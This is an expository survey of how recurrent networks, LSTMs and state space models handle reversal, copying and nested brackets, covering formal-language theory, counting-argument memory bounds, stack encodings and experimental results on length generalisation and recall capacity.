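# Recurrent networks, fixed-size memory and external stacks on nested and reversed sequences

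## Recurrent networks, automata and stacks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores everything it retains in a vector of fixed length, the hidden state. Because this vector does not grow with the input, it can hold only so much of a long sequence. The limit is clearest when the network must reproduce an earlier stretch of the input in reverse order or match every closing bracket to the bracket that opened it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to remove the limit by connecting the network to an external stack, a memory that grows with the input but exposes only its most recent item. Judging whether that works requires some vocabulary from the theory of formal languages.

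### What a recurrent network carries forward

Every recurrent network applies one rule over and over:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here x_t is a vector that encodes the t-th symbol, h_t is the hidden state after the network has read that symbol, and f is a function with learned parameters. The same f applies at every step, so the network can run on an input of any length.

The simple RNN, which has no gates, goes back to Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). Its usual form today is h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b), where W and U are matrices, b is a vector, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. Elman trained his networks to predict the next item in a stream. In one simulation he put the consonants b, d and g in random order, then placed one a after every b, two i's after every d and three u's after every g. On a new sequence, the trained network's error was high for consonants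 and low for vowels. Predicting the vowels takes memory, because a u can be followed by either another u or a consonant.

Simple RNNs are hard to train over long gaps. Training sends an error signal backwards through the time steps, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor, so over many steps it shrinks towards zero or blows up exponentially. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, analysed this problem and proposed the LSTM, a recurrent network with an extra memory cell c_t whose content passes from step to step by addition. In the form now common,

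c_t = f_t ∘ c_(t−1) + i_t ∘ c̃_t
h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)

where c̃_t is the proposed new content and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates f_t, i_t and o_t are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current symbol and the previous hidden state. They control how much old content stays, how much new content enters and how much of the cell the rest of the network sees. The 1997 design had no forget gate f_t; old content simply stayed. With it Hochreiter and Schmidhuber bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

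The addition also lets the cell count. If f_t and i_t both stay at 1, and c̃_t is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, the cell holds the number of brackets still open. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that an LSTM can count this way without a built-in limit, whereas in a simple RNN the tanh squashes the running total at every step. But a counter doesn't record the order of the symbols, which is needed to reverse them.

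### Languages and the machines that recognise them

A formal language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet, and the set may be infinite. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others.

The simplest such machine is the finite automaton. It has a fixed, finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. It accepts a string if it ends in one of the designated states. Two states are enough to tell whether a binary string contains an odd number of 1s, because the machine can switch state at every 1 and stay put at every 0. The languages that finite automata recognise are the regular languages.

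The automaton's rule has the same form as the recurrent update, and Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland showed that a simple RNN can learn to mimic a finite automaton closely, both in its behaviour and in its internal states. Unlike an automaton's state, the RNN's hidden state consists of real numbers, so the number of distinct states depends on their precision.

A stack is a memory in which only the most recently added item, called the top, can be read or removed. Pushing adds an item, popping removes the top item, and a no-op leaves the stack unchanged. A finite automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton. Its next move depends on its state, the input symbol and the top of the stack, and the stack may grow without limit.

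Pushdown automata recognise exactly the context-free languages, those that a context-free grammar can generate. Such a grammar is a list of rules, each of which replaces a single variable with a string, wherever the variable occurs. For example, the rules S → 0S0, S → 1S1 and S → # define an infinite language. Starting from S, they can produce 0S0, then 00S00, then 001S100 and finally 001#100. Each use of either of the first two rules adds a matching pair of symbols around S, so the string grows from the inside and the symbols nearest the centre on each side form a pair.

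The table lists four languages that serve as running examples. In it, w is any binary string and w^R is w reversed. The classes of the reversal and copying languages are taken from *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024).

| Language | Form | A member | Not a member | Machine required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked reversal | w#w^R | 001#100 | 001#001 | Deterministic pushdown automaton |
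| Unmarked reversal | ww^R | 001100 | 001001 | Nondeterministic pushdown automaton |
| Dyck language, two kinds of bracket | correct nesting | ([]) | ([)] | Deterministic pushdown automaton |
| Exact copying | w#w | 001#001 | 001#100 | Automaton with a tape |

A Dyck language contains the correctly nested strings over k kinds of brackets. With one kind, a single counter is enough, since a string belongs to the language exactly when the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. With two kinds, a separate counter for each would wrongly accept ([)], because every bracket opens before it closes and the totals match, even though the order is wrong. A stack rejects the string because the square bracket is still on top of the round one when the round one closes.

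### A pushdown automaton at work

The machine for marked reversal needs two working states, storing and matching. While storing, it pushes every 0 or 1 that it reads. At # it leaves the stack alone and changes to matching. While matching, it compares each input symbol with the top of the stack, pops if they agree and rejects if they differ. It accepts if the stack is empty when the input ends. On 001#100 this gives:

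| Symbol read | Action | Stack afterwards (top at right) | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | empty | storing |
| 0 | push 0 | 0 | storing |
| 0 | push 0 | 0 0 | storing |
| 1 | push 1 | 0 0 1 | storing |
| # | no-op | 0 0 1 | matching |
| 1 | pop 1 | 0 0 | matching |
| 0 | pop 0 | 0 | matching |
| 0 | pop 0 | empty | matching |

The stack is empty when the input ends, so the machine accepts. Given 011#11, it would pop two 1s and reach the end of the input with a 0 still on the stack, so it would reject. The same two states handle strings of any length, because only the stack has to grow with the input.

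In the copying example, 001#001, the stack again holds 0 0 1 after the marker, with the 1 on top, but the next input symbol corresponds to the 0 that went in first. To reach that 0, the machine would have to pop the two symbols above it, which it needs later. Its finite set of states can record a few popped symbols, but not an arbitrarily long sequence of them. Copying requires first-in, first-out access, as in a queue, whereas a stack is last-in, first-out. Links drawn between corresponding symbols therefore cross in a copy, while in a reversal they nest inside one another.

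A machine with a single stack cannot perform exact copying, however it uses the stack, because exact copying is not a context-free language. A machine with a tape can, because its read and write position can move in both directions, which lets it return to the start of w and read it again in the original order. A second stack also works, because moving the contents of one stack to the other reverses their order. Copying and reversal are useful to compare in experiments because they require the same amount of memory and differ only in the order of access.

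### When nothing marks the middle

In marked reversal, a pushdown automaton stops pushing when it reaches the separator. It has at most one possible move at every point, so it is deterministic. Without the separator, the middle of a string such as 001100 might come after any symbol, and a machine that reads from left to right cannot determine which.

A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible moves at the same point. It follows all of them in parallel, each run with its own copy of the stack, and accepts if at least one run succeeds. On 001100, the run that places the middle after the first 0 pops that 0 against the second, then fails because it reads a 1 with an empty stack. The run that places the middle after 00 fails because the next symbol is 1 and the top of the stack is 0. The run that places it after 001 matches 1, 0 and 0 in turn and accepts. Runs that place it later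 either meet a mismatch or finish with symbols left on the stack.

Nondeterminism lets pushdown automata recognise more languages, though it makes no such difference for finite automata. In particular, no deterministic pushdown automaton recognises unmarked reversal, because a complete string in the language may also be the beginning of a longer one. For example, a run of 0s followed by 11 and an equally long run of 0s is in the language. To confirm this, a deterministic machine must use up its record of the first run's length, which it may need again if the input continues.

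DuSell (2023) points out in *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* that a recurrent network takes exactly one step per input symbol, like a pushdown automaton that cannot make extra stack moves between symbols. This further restriction reduces the set of languages that deterministic pushdown automata can recognize, but does not affect nondeterministic ones.

### Three ways of posing the task

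Researchers turn a language into a training task in one of three ways, and scores from different ways are not comparable.

In next-symbol prediction, also called language modelling, the network reads a prefix and assigns a probability to each symbol that might follow, including an end-of-sequence symbol. DuSell trains networks this way. In 001#100, the first three symbols are random and cannot be predicted, but they determine everything after #, so only the second half tests memory.

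Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues object in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) that the correct probabilities depend on the lengths in the training data. In palindromes of length two over a and b, an initial a is always followed by another a, but in those of length three this happens only half the time. The correct probabilities may therefore change when a network is tested on new lengths, whatever it has learned about palindromes. An alternative is to test whether the network can predict which symbols are possible next, instead of how probable each is. For marked reversal this still tests memory, since only one continuation is possible after #. For unmarked reversal it is much less demanding, because both 0 and 1 are possible at every point and the network only has to decide whether the string could end there.

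Delétang and colleagues used the second way, transduction, in which the network reads one string and outputs another. In their reversal task, the network reads a string such as aabba, then receives blank symbols while it outputs abbaa. The first blank serves as the separator, so the network doesn't have to find the middle itself. Their score is the share of output symbols that are correct, so random guessing on a binary alphabet scores about 50%.

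The third way is recognition, in which the network reads a whole string and accepts or rejects it, as in the definition of a formal language. Butoi and colleagues argue that claims about classes of languages need this kind of test, because experiments on string-to-string functions give evidence about a hierarchy of functions rather than of languages. Delétang and colleagues had treated the two as interchangeable because the machines involved use the same kinds of memory. That seems fair for reversal, since both versions require storing all of w. But the results can differ. Delétang and colleagues' recurrent networks perfectly solved a task that involves tracking a position on a five-place cycle, while Butoi and colleagues' best networks reached only 93% on the recognition version, which also requires checking the string's format.

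Recognition also needs negative examples. Random strings make poor ones because most do not have exactly one # in the middle, so a network can reject them without comparing the two halves. Butoi and colleagues therefore produce half of their candidate negatives by making a few random edits to members of the language.

### Longer inputs than in training

Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Butoi and colleagues, for example, train on strings of up to 40 symbols and test on strings of up to 500. A test within the training range would give little evidence that a network has learned stack-like behaviour, because a finite automaton could also pass it. Marked reversals of at most 40 symbols have first halves of at most 19, and there are 1,048,575 binary strings of that length or less. An automaton with roughly two million states could store and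 match them all, but it would fail on longer reversals.

Even so, a network can fail on long inputs for more than one reason. Infinitely many rules fit any finite training set but give different answers on longer strings, so training may settle on a wrong rule even when the network could represent the right one. Butoi and colleagues try to distinguish this from an inability to represent the right rule by selecting among their trained networks in two ways, once with held-out strings of the training lengths and once with strings up to twice as long. Delétang and colleagues report the best of ten runs, which shows whether an architecture can learn the task at all, but an average over the ten would be needed to show how often it does.

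Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a stack helps. Proofs establish what a network can represent under stated assumptions about numerical precision and computing time, but not whether training would find the right parameters. Controlled experiments on artificial languages show what training does find, but only for the architecture, data and sequence lengths tested, and a failure may be due to the training procedure. Because a high score does not show how a network reached it, some researchers inspect trained networks to see whether the pushes and pops resemble those in the trace above. Tests on natural language are the closest to practical use but the hardest to interpret, because real text mixes nesting with vocabulary, topic and much else, so a better score may not come from better handling of nesting.

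## Why a fixed-size memory must fail on long reversals

To predict the second half of a marked reversal w#w^R, a recurrent network must have all of w in its hidden state when it reaches the separator, because it must predict each symbol of w^R before seeing it. A network with a fixed-size hidden state must therefore fail once w exceeds a certain length, which DuSell gives as a reason for adding a stack. A short counting argument proves that it must fail, and extending the argument gives lower bounds on the network's error.

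### Two strings, one state

Suppose the network's state, meaning everything that passes from one time step to the next, occupies b bits. For an LSTM, this includes the memory cell. It excludes the learned weights, because they are the same for every input. The state can take at most 2^b values, while there are 2^n binary strings of length n. If n is greater than b, two different strings u and v must therefore leave the network in the same state after the separator.

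For example, a two-bit state has four possible values, but there are eight binary strings of length three, so at least two strings must lead to the same state. Suppose 001 and 011 do. The correct continuation is 100 after 001# and 110 after 011#. Both begin with 1, so the network can get that symbol right. It then reads the 1, moves to the same new state in both cases, and makes the same prediction for the second symbol. But the correct second symbol is 0 for 001 and 1 for 011, so the network gets one of them wrong. Any two strings u and v that lead to the same state cause such an error at the first position where u^R and v^R differ.

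A network that only accepts or rejects whole strings also fails. If the prefixes u# and v# leave it in the same state, then reading u^R after either one also leaves it in the same state. It therefore accepts both u#u^R and v#u^R or rejects both, although only u#u^R belongs to the language.

The proof does not depend on the network's gates, layers or training. Changing the weights can change which strings produce the same memory state, but some always will. The proof does require a finite number of bits, so it does not apply to a network with unlimited precision. It also does not apply to a network with an external stack, because a stack that holds n binary symbols can have 2^n different contents, so the number of possible contents grows as fast as the number of strings the network must distinguish.

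Automata theory has a general version of this argument, the Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957. Two prefixes are equivalent if every continuation puts either both of them in the language or neither. The smallest deterministic finite automaton for a language has one state for each equivalence class, and the language is regular only if the number of classes is finite. In marked reversal, u# and v# are never equivalent when u and v differ, because u^R completes the first and not the second. There are therefore infinitely many classes, and no finite automaton recognises the language. A recurrent network with a b-bit state is a finite automaton with at most 2^b states, so it cannot recognise the language either. But if b is 8,192, the number of possible states has 2,467 digits, so it also matters at what length the limit begins to affect performance, and by how much.

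### How large the errors must be

Let w be a random binary string of length n, with all 2^n strings equally likely. For each state that the network can be in after the separator, there is at most one string whose reversal it would predict without any error. It can therefore reverse at most 2^b of the 2^n strings perfectly:

P(exact reversal) ≤ 2^(b−n)

If a network's state is ten bits too small to store a uniformly random sequence, its chance of reversing the sequence correctly is below one in a thousand. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding bound for copying in *Repeat After Me*. The same argument applies to reversal because the order of the output symbols doesn't change the number of possible outputs.

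Exact reversal is a strict measure, since one wrong symbol in a thousand counts as failure. Language models are usually scored by prediction loss instead, which is −log₂ of the probability the network assigned to the correct symbol. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and one bit if it was 1/2. The expected total loss over the second half of the string is at least n − b bits.

To see why, multiply the probabilities that the network gives to the successive correct symbols. The product, q(w), is the probability of the whole reversal, and the total loss is −log₂ q(w). Among strings that lead to the same state, the values of q(w) add up to at most 1, because they are probabilities of different continuations from the same starting point. With at most 2^b states, the values for all 2^n strings add up to at most 2^b, so their average is at most 2^(b−n). The function −log₂ is convex, which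 means that the average loss is at least the loss at the average probability:

E[−log₂ q(w)] ≥ −log₂ E[q(w)] ≥ n − b

So every bit missing from the state costs at least one bit of loss. Per symbol the bound is 1 − b/n, which approaches one bit, the loss from pure guessing, as the string gets longer. (DuSell measures loss in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

The bound on accuracy uses the binary entropy function,

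H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e)

which measures the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability e. Suppose that the network gets a fraction e of the symbols wrong on average, where e is at most one half. Anyone who had the network, its state after the separator and a list of the positions where it errs could reconstruct w, by running the network and flipping the wrong predictions. The state supplies at most b bits and the list at most nH(e) bits. Together they must supply the n bits of w, so

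H(e) ≥ 1 − b/n

In *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues prove a bound of this form for non-quantum memories from which a reader must be able to recover any single bit with a given probability. They also show that some codes come within a logarithmic term of this bound.

If the state has half as many bits as w has symbols, H(e) must be at least one half, so the network gets at least about 11% of the symbols wrong. A network that stored half the symbols exactly and guessed the others would get 25% wrong. A better method is to choose 2^b strings in advance so that every possible w is close to one of them, and to store only which one is closest. This spreads the errors over the whole string.

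| State size as a share of length (b/n) | Least possible loss per symbol | Least possible share of wrong symbols | Share wrong if the network stores b symbols and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 bits | 1.3% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.50 bits | 11% | 25% |
| 25% | 0.75 bits | 21% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 0.90 bits | 32% | 45% |

Even with the best possible code, per-symbol accuracy therefore falls gradually beyond the limit, while the chance of an exact reversal drops sharply within a few symbols.

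### Nested brackets need memory for depth

With brackets, the network can forget a pair as soon as it closes, but it must remember which brackets are still open, in order. A string of the form ()()… can run to a million symbols and never have more than one open bracket, but if 500,000 opening brackets come before their partners, the network must remember all 500,000.

If there are k kinds of bracket and m of them are open, there are k^m possible lists, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. The state must have a separate value for each, so b must be at least m log₂ k. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, prove this for networks that predict which symbols may come next in strings nested at most m deep. A hidden state of d units with p bits each has at most 2^(dp) values, so it needs

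d ≥ (m log₂ k) / p

units. This holds for any update rule, however much computation it uses. They also prove that simple RNNs and LSTMs can do the task with a number of units that is within a constant factor of this minimum.

With two kinds of bracket, memory must hold one bit per open bracket. A run of opening brackets followed by the matching closing ones is in effect a binary reversal, with the first closing bracket marking where the reversed half begins. The bounds on exact answers, loss and accuracy also apply to such strings, with the depth m in place of the length n.

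With one kind of bracket, all lists of unclosed brackets of the same length are identical, so the network only needs to count them. Counting from 0 to m takes about log₂(m+1) bits, so a 20-bit counter can track a depth of a million and a 32-bit counter more than four billion. A fixed-size state still limits the depth, but no realistic test would reach that limit. Because an LSTM can count, its success on this language is not evidence that it has a stack-like memory.

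### Recognition can take much less memory than prediction

The proof shows that a network with too small a state must misjudge some string, but in recognition the misjudged strings can be very rare. Magniez, Mathieu and Nayak (2009), in *Recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model*, studied how much memory an algorithm needs to check brackets of two kinds in one left-to-right pass. A deterministic algorithm needs memory proportional to the input length n, but one that uses random numbers and may occasionally err can manage with a multiple of √n · log n bits.

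The algorithm saves memory by storing a fingerprint of the symbols instead of the symbols themselves. For marked reversal, it chooses a large prime p and a random number α below p. While reading w, it adds α^i to a running total whenever the i-th symbol is a 1. After the separator, it counts i back down from n, the length of w, and subtracts α^i whenever the symbol is a 1. It accepts if the count ends at zero and the total is zero modulo p. A true reversal always passes. For any other second half of the same length, the total is a nonzero polynomial in α of degree at most n, which has at most n roots modulo p, so the string passes with probability at most about n/p. If w has a million symbols and p is about 10^12, that bound is about one in a million, and the algorithm stores only a few numbers of about 40 bits each.

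One fingerprint is not enough for brackets in general, because errors at the same depth can cancel. In (][), both pairs are mismatched, but the round brackets open and close at the same depth, so their contributions add up to zero. Magniez and colleagues therefore divide the input into blocks of √n symbols, directly check the pairs that close within a block, and keep a separate fingerprint for the brackets that each block leaves open. *The space complexity of recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model* (2010) gives the memory of this one-pass algorithm as a multiple of √(n log n) bits. It proves that no one-pass algorithm can do much better, and that even a small number of passes cannot reduce the requirement to a multiple of log n.

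A fingerprint cannot be turned back into w, so it is useless for prediction or transduction, and the bounds in the table apply in full to those tasks. In recognition, a network could in principle use one to reject nearly all the corrupted reversals in a test set without having stored w, so a high score on strings longer than b would not contradict the proof.

### The ceiling for a network of ordinary size

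A hidden state of 256 units in 32-bit arithmetic occupies 8,192 bits. A simple RNN of this size cannot perfectly reverse all binary strings of more than 8,192 symbols, and cannot keep track of two kinds of bracket nested more than 8,192 deep. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, each symbol takes five bits and the limit on reversals falls to 1,638 symbols. An LSTM with 256 units also has 256 memory cells, which doubles these limits.

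These are nominal ceilings, and a real network would probably fall well short of them. To use all 32 bits of a unit, the network would have to give a distinct meaning to each of about four billion values, preserve the differences through thousands of multiplications and roundings, and tell neighbouring values apart at the end. Gradient descent would also struggle to find such a code, since a tiny change to one weight could scramble it. The tanh function causes a smaller loss by limiting each unit to values between −1 and 1, which make up only about half of the available floating-point values.

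Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much trained networks retain. After an extensive search for good training settings, they trained each network to reproduce a vector of random numbers some steps after receiving it. With a vector of 64 numbers, networks with fewer than 64 units per layer made errors, and those with more reproduced it almost perfectly. Capacity was therefore about one real number per hidden unit, and error varied with network size in the same way for simple RNNs, LSTMs and the other recurrent designs they tried.

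The experiment does not directly give a maximum length for reversals. If a network used one unit per binary symbol, 256 units would hold 256 symbols, or 1/32 of the nominal ceiling, but a real number reproduced with a small error can carry several bits. The networks also received the whole vector at once rather than symbol by symbol.

Collins and colleagues also report that a recurrent network can store about five bits of information about its task per parameter during training. By this measure, the 65,536 recurrent weights of a simple RNN with 256 units could hold roughly 330,000 bits, forty times the nominal size of its hidden state. The network cannot use this capacity to store a new string for reversal, because its weights stay fixed while it reads.

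### State space models have the same limit

Many recent sequence models are again recurrent. State space models such as Mamba update their state by a rule that is linear in the previous state, which makes them faster to train on long inputs than an LSTM. Linear attention models keep a matrix, and each symbol adds the product of a key vector and a value vector to it. Multiplying the matrix by a later query vector retrieves the values whose keys resemble the query. These recent models often have much larger states than older recurrent networks. *Naju* (2026), which proposes a new state space model, lists state sizes of 8,192 numbers per layer for a small version of Mamba and 16,384 for a small version of its successor, Mamba-2.

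The counting argument applies to any model with a finite set of states, a rule for updating the state and a rule for producing an output from it. Jelassi and colleagues define this class, which includes Mamba, linear attention and LSTMs. Adding layers increases the memory size of b bits by a fixed amount, but b still does not grow with the input. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, derives a similar limit from Fano's inequality, which, like the binary entropy bound, relates error rates to remaining uncertainty. The limit holds for every model whose state and computation per step do not grow with the input. Zhou sorts 52 architectures by whether they meet these conditions, and finds in experiments with five of them that recall stays strictly below the limit.

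Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much of the state's nominal capacity is usable for copying. They trained single-layer linear attention models to copy random sequences over a vocabulary of 4,096 symbols, and froze the state while the model produced its copy. With a state of S numbers, the models got about S/30 symbols right. Each symbol carries 12 bits, so this is roughly 0.4 bits per number in the state, compared with a nominal 32 bits in 32-bit arithmetic. The estimate is rough because a wrong prediction can still reflect some stored information.

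One cause of the gap is interference. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, examined Mamba on associative recall, a task in which the model reads a list of key–value pairs and must then give the value that belongs to a particular key. They prove that any recurrent model with a fixed-size state needs a number of bits proportional to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They then looked inside trained models and found that a layer superimposes all the pairs in a single table of N × D numbers. Retrieving one value also picks up a little of every other pair, and this noise grows with the square root of the number of pairs. For F pairs and a vocabulary of V symbols, they derive the approximate chance of a correct answer as

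Φ(√(ND/F) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and F is large compared with N and D. With a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula gives even odds at about 14 table entries per pair and 98% at about 33. The derivation is for a simplified, linear version of Mamba, but full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape once Koren and colleagues had adjusted one constant. They kept the best of several training runs for each size, so the curve describes what a model can store, and a typical run may do worse.

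### Failures below the ceiling

Trained networks often fail on sequences far shorter than their memory could store. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a linear attention model on ordinary text, then gave it passages of 4,096 tokens to copy. It predicted about 50% of the tokens correctly, roughly the same as when it had not seen the passage. After further training on copying, the same model, with a state of the same size, reached 99.8%. Little of this was due to guessing from context, since its accuracy without the passage had fallen to 22%. The state had already been large enough, but training on ordinary text had not taught the model to use it for copying.

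Models with states of equal size can also differ widely in how much they recall. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single-layer models to copy 4,096 random tokens, the simplest form of linear attention got 3,743 right, while the more elaborate Kimi Delta Attention got only 1,988. Kimi Delta Attention had not learned to switch off its forgetting mechanism in many parts of the state, so it kept erasing part of what it had stored. Collins and colleagues likewise concluded that memory for inputs was not the practical bottleneck in their experiments. On character-level text prediction, networks with the same number of parameters performed about equally well even with different numbers of hidden units.

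The proof assumes that all 2^n strings are equally likely, so a network can succeed on strings longer than b if they are predictable. If some patterns are so common that each symbol carries only half a bit of information on average, a good code needs only about n/2 bits. Lindqvist and Orvieto's models did indeed copy real text more accurately than random tokens. A test of the limit therefore needs random strings.

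The ceiling is also far above the lengths that researchers usually test. The longest reversals in Butoi and colleagues' experiments have halves of 249 symbols, which is about 3% of the 8,192 bits in a 256-unit state and less than one symbol per unit. If a simple RNN of that size fails on such a string, the cause is probably not a lack of room in the hidden state, and adding units may not help.

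## What unlimited precision and limited nesting change

The counting proof assumes a state with a fixed number of bits, but a single exact real or rational number can hold any amount of information. The proof also does not rule out success on bracket strings of any length whose nesting stays within a fixed depth. Theorists have designed networks by hand for both cases, and the designs differ greatly in how well they tolerate rounding.

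### A Turing machine in the hidden state

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. A Turing machine's tape is equivalent to two stacks, one for the symbols on each side of the read-write head, so the main task in the simulation is to store a stack in a single number.

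One way to store a stack of 0s and 1s in a single number is to write it as a base-4 fraction g, with the top item as the first digit. The digit 1 stands for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. Pushing a 0 changes g to g/4 + 1/4, and pushing a 1 changes it to g/4 + 3/4. To read the top item, the network computes σ(4g − 2), where σ changes numbers below 0 to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the top item is a 0, g lies between 1/4 and 1/2 and the result is 0. If it is a 1, g is at least 3/4 and the result is 1. The encoding leaves some digits unused to keep a gap between these two ranges, because σ is continuous and could not otherwise give exactly 0 for one range and exactly 1 for the other.

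*Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) gave the first proof, using fewer than 100,000 units and an encoding that made the simulation exponentially slow. The 1992 version needs about 1,000 units and runs in linear time. A later version by Siegelmann and Sontag needs 886 units and takes one network step for each step of the Turing machine.

These theorems assume unlimited time as well as unlimited precision, since a Turing machine may keep computing long after it has read its input. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) points out that neither assumption generally holds in practice. It adds that a neural Turing machine, which is a network with an external memory, is no more powerful than a finite automaton at finite precision, because its memory does not grow with the input.

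### Brackets as digits

Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, removed the need for extra time. Their network is a simple RNN that takes one step per symbol and uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, in place of tanh. For two kinds of bracket, it stores the stack as a fraction s in base 5. A round bracket is the digit 2, a square bracket is the digit 4, and the most recent bracket comes first. If d is the digit for the bracket in question, the operations are:

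push: s ← s/5 + d/5
pop: s ← 5s − d

On ([()]) this gives:

| Symbol read | Calculation | s | s in base 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0/5 + 2/5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| [ | 0.4/5 + 4/5 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| ( | 0.88/5 + 2/5 | 0.576 | 0.242 |
| ) | 5 × 0.576 − 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| ] | 5 × 0.88 − 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ) | 5 × 0.4 − 2 | 0 | 0 |

A simple RNN has to multiply its state by the same matrix at every step, but here a push divides by 5 and a pop multiplies by 5. Korsky and Berwick therefore use two hidden units, one for the result of a push and the other for the result of a pop. Each input symbol adds a large negative number to the unit that does not apply, which the ReLU then sets to zero. Four more units detect a closing bracket of the wrong kind and store the error. For example, if ] arrives when s is 0.4, one of them computes 4 − 5 × 0.4 = 2, and any positive value marks a mismatch. The string is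 correctly nested exactly when all six units end at zero.

To cover all context-free languages, Korsky and Berwick use Chomsky and Schützenberger's theorem that every such language can be produced by intersecting a Dyck language with a regular language and then relabelling the symbols. But recovering the brackets from the relabelled symbols can be the hard part. In unmarked reversal, a 0 stands for an opening bracket in the first half and a closing bracket in the second, so a network that receives plain 0s and 1s must still find the middle. The construction handles such a language only if the symbols arrive already labelled as brackets.

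### Which items rounding destroys

Each base-5 digit takes up log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. One hidden unit can therefore hold roughly 10 levels of nesting in a 32-bit floating-point number, which has 24 significant bits, and 22 levels in a 64-bit number, which has 53. The base-4 encoding holds only slightly more. Weiss and colleagues estimate that it has room for about 15 pushed zeros in 32-bit arithmetic, but with 24 significant bits the value stops changing after 12.

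Beyond this depth, the encoding determines which items are lost. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant base-5 digits and reads ( [ [ (. With the newest bracket first, the exact state is 0.2442 in base 5, and the machine stores 0.244. The next three pops work, but the state is then zero, so the stack looks empty although the oldest bracket is still open. The machine could instead store the stack as a whole number with the newest bracket as the last digit, so that a push is s ← 5s + d. The exact state is then 2442, but the machine stores 2440. This loses the newest bracket, so the next pop goes wrong.

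Even within the available depth, small errors can grow. In Korsky and Berwick's encoding, a push divides any existing error by 5 and a pop multiplies it by 5, so an error stays small while the stack grows and becomes large as the oldest items return to the top. Slightly wrong weights have the same effect. If the multiplier for a push were 0.2002 instead of 0.2, six opening brackets followed by their matching closing brackets would produce an error of at least 0.3 after five pops, and the network would reject the string. Weiss and colleagues think gradient descent is unlikely to find a solution that depends on such precise arithmetic.

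### Counting at finite precision

Korsky and Berwick prove that ReLU networks with a fixed number of bits per unit recognise exactly the regular languages. The same is true of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM without a separate memory cell. Weiss and colleagues use a looser definition of finite precision, which limits the digits after the point but lets whole numbers grow. Under that definition, ReLU networks and LSTMs can count without limit, but GRUs and simple RNNs with tanh cannot. The looser definition is reasonable for counters, since a 32-bit floating-point number can count in ones up to 16,777,216.

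The GRU fails because of how it updates its state:

h_t = z_t ∘ h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) ∘ h̃_t

Here h̃_t is the proposed new content, with entries between −1 and 1, and the gate z_t decides how much of the old state to keep. The new state is a weighted average of the two, so it always stays in that range. An LSTM avoids this restriction because its gates for old and new content are separate, so both can be 1. Both gates are then at the end of their range, where small disturbances hardly affect them. The same restriction affects Korsky and Berwick's bracket encoding, because a GRU cannot multiply its state by 5. They instead shrink the entire encoded number by a constant factor at every step, so in floating point it would soon become too small to represent, however shallow the nesting.

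Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to recognise a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, with at most 100 of each in training. The LSTM was correct up to 256 of each, and the values in some of its memory cells rose steadily and then fell. It failed on longer strings because its gates were not quite at their limits, so it might add 0.99 for each a but subtract only 0.98 for each b. From 39 a's onwards, the GRU wrongly accepted strings with one extra b, and none of its units was clearly counting. Delétang and colleagues also found that LSTMs can solve some counting tasks that go beyond regular languages.

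Counting doesn't help much with reversal. After n symbols, a counter that moves by at most one per step has at most 2n + 1 possible values, so a machine with k counters and q internal states has at most q(2n + 1)^k configurations. This bound grows far more slowly than 2^n, the number of strings the machine would need to distinguish. A machine with ten counters and one internal state has too few configurations at n = 72.

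### A hierarchy by memory

*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) classifies networks by how the number of states they can reach grows with input length. It covers saturated networks, whose weights are so large that every gate is fully open or shut and every tanh gives an extreme value. Saturation rules out encodings such as Korsky and Berwick's, which need exact intermediate values.

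| Saturated network | States reachable after n symbols | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN, GRU | a fixed number | constant |
| LSTM, QRNN | polynomial in n | proportional to log n |
| RNN with a stack | exponential in n | proportional to n |

Only the networks in the last row have enough memory to reverse sequences of any length. Some of the limits also hold without saturation. Merrill and colleagues prove that none of the networks in the first two rows can turn every binary string into the number it represents. That number grows exponentially with the length of the string, but the state of a simple RNN or GRU stays between −1 and 1, and the memory cell of an LSTM or QRNN grows at most linearly. So none of these networks can use the growing whole number described above as a stack.

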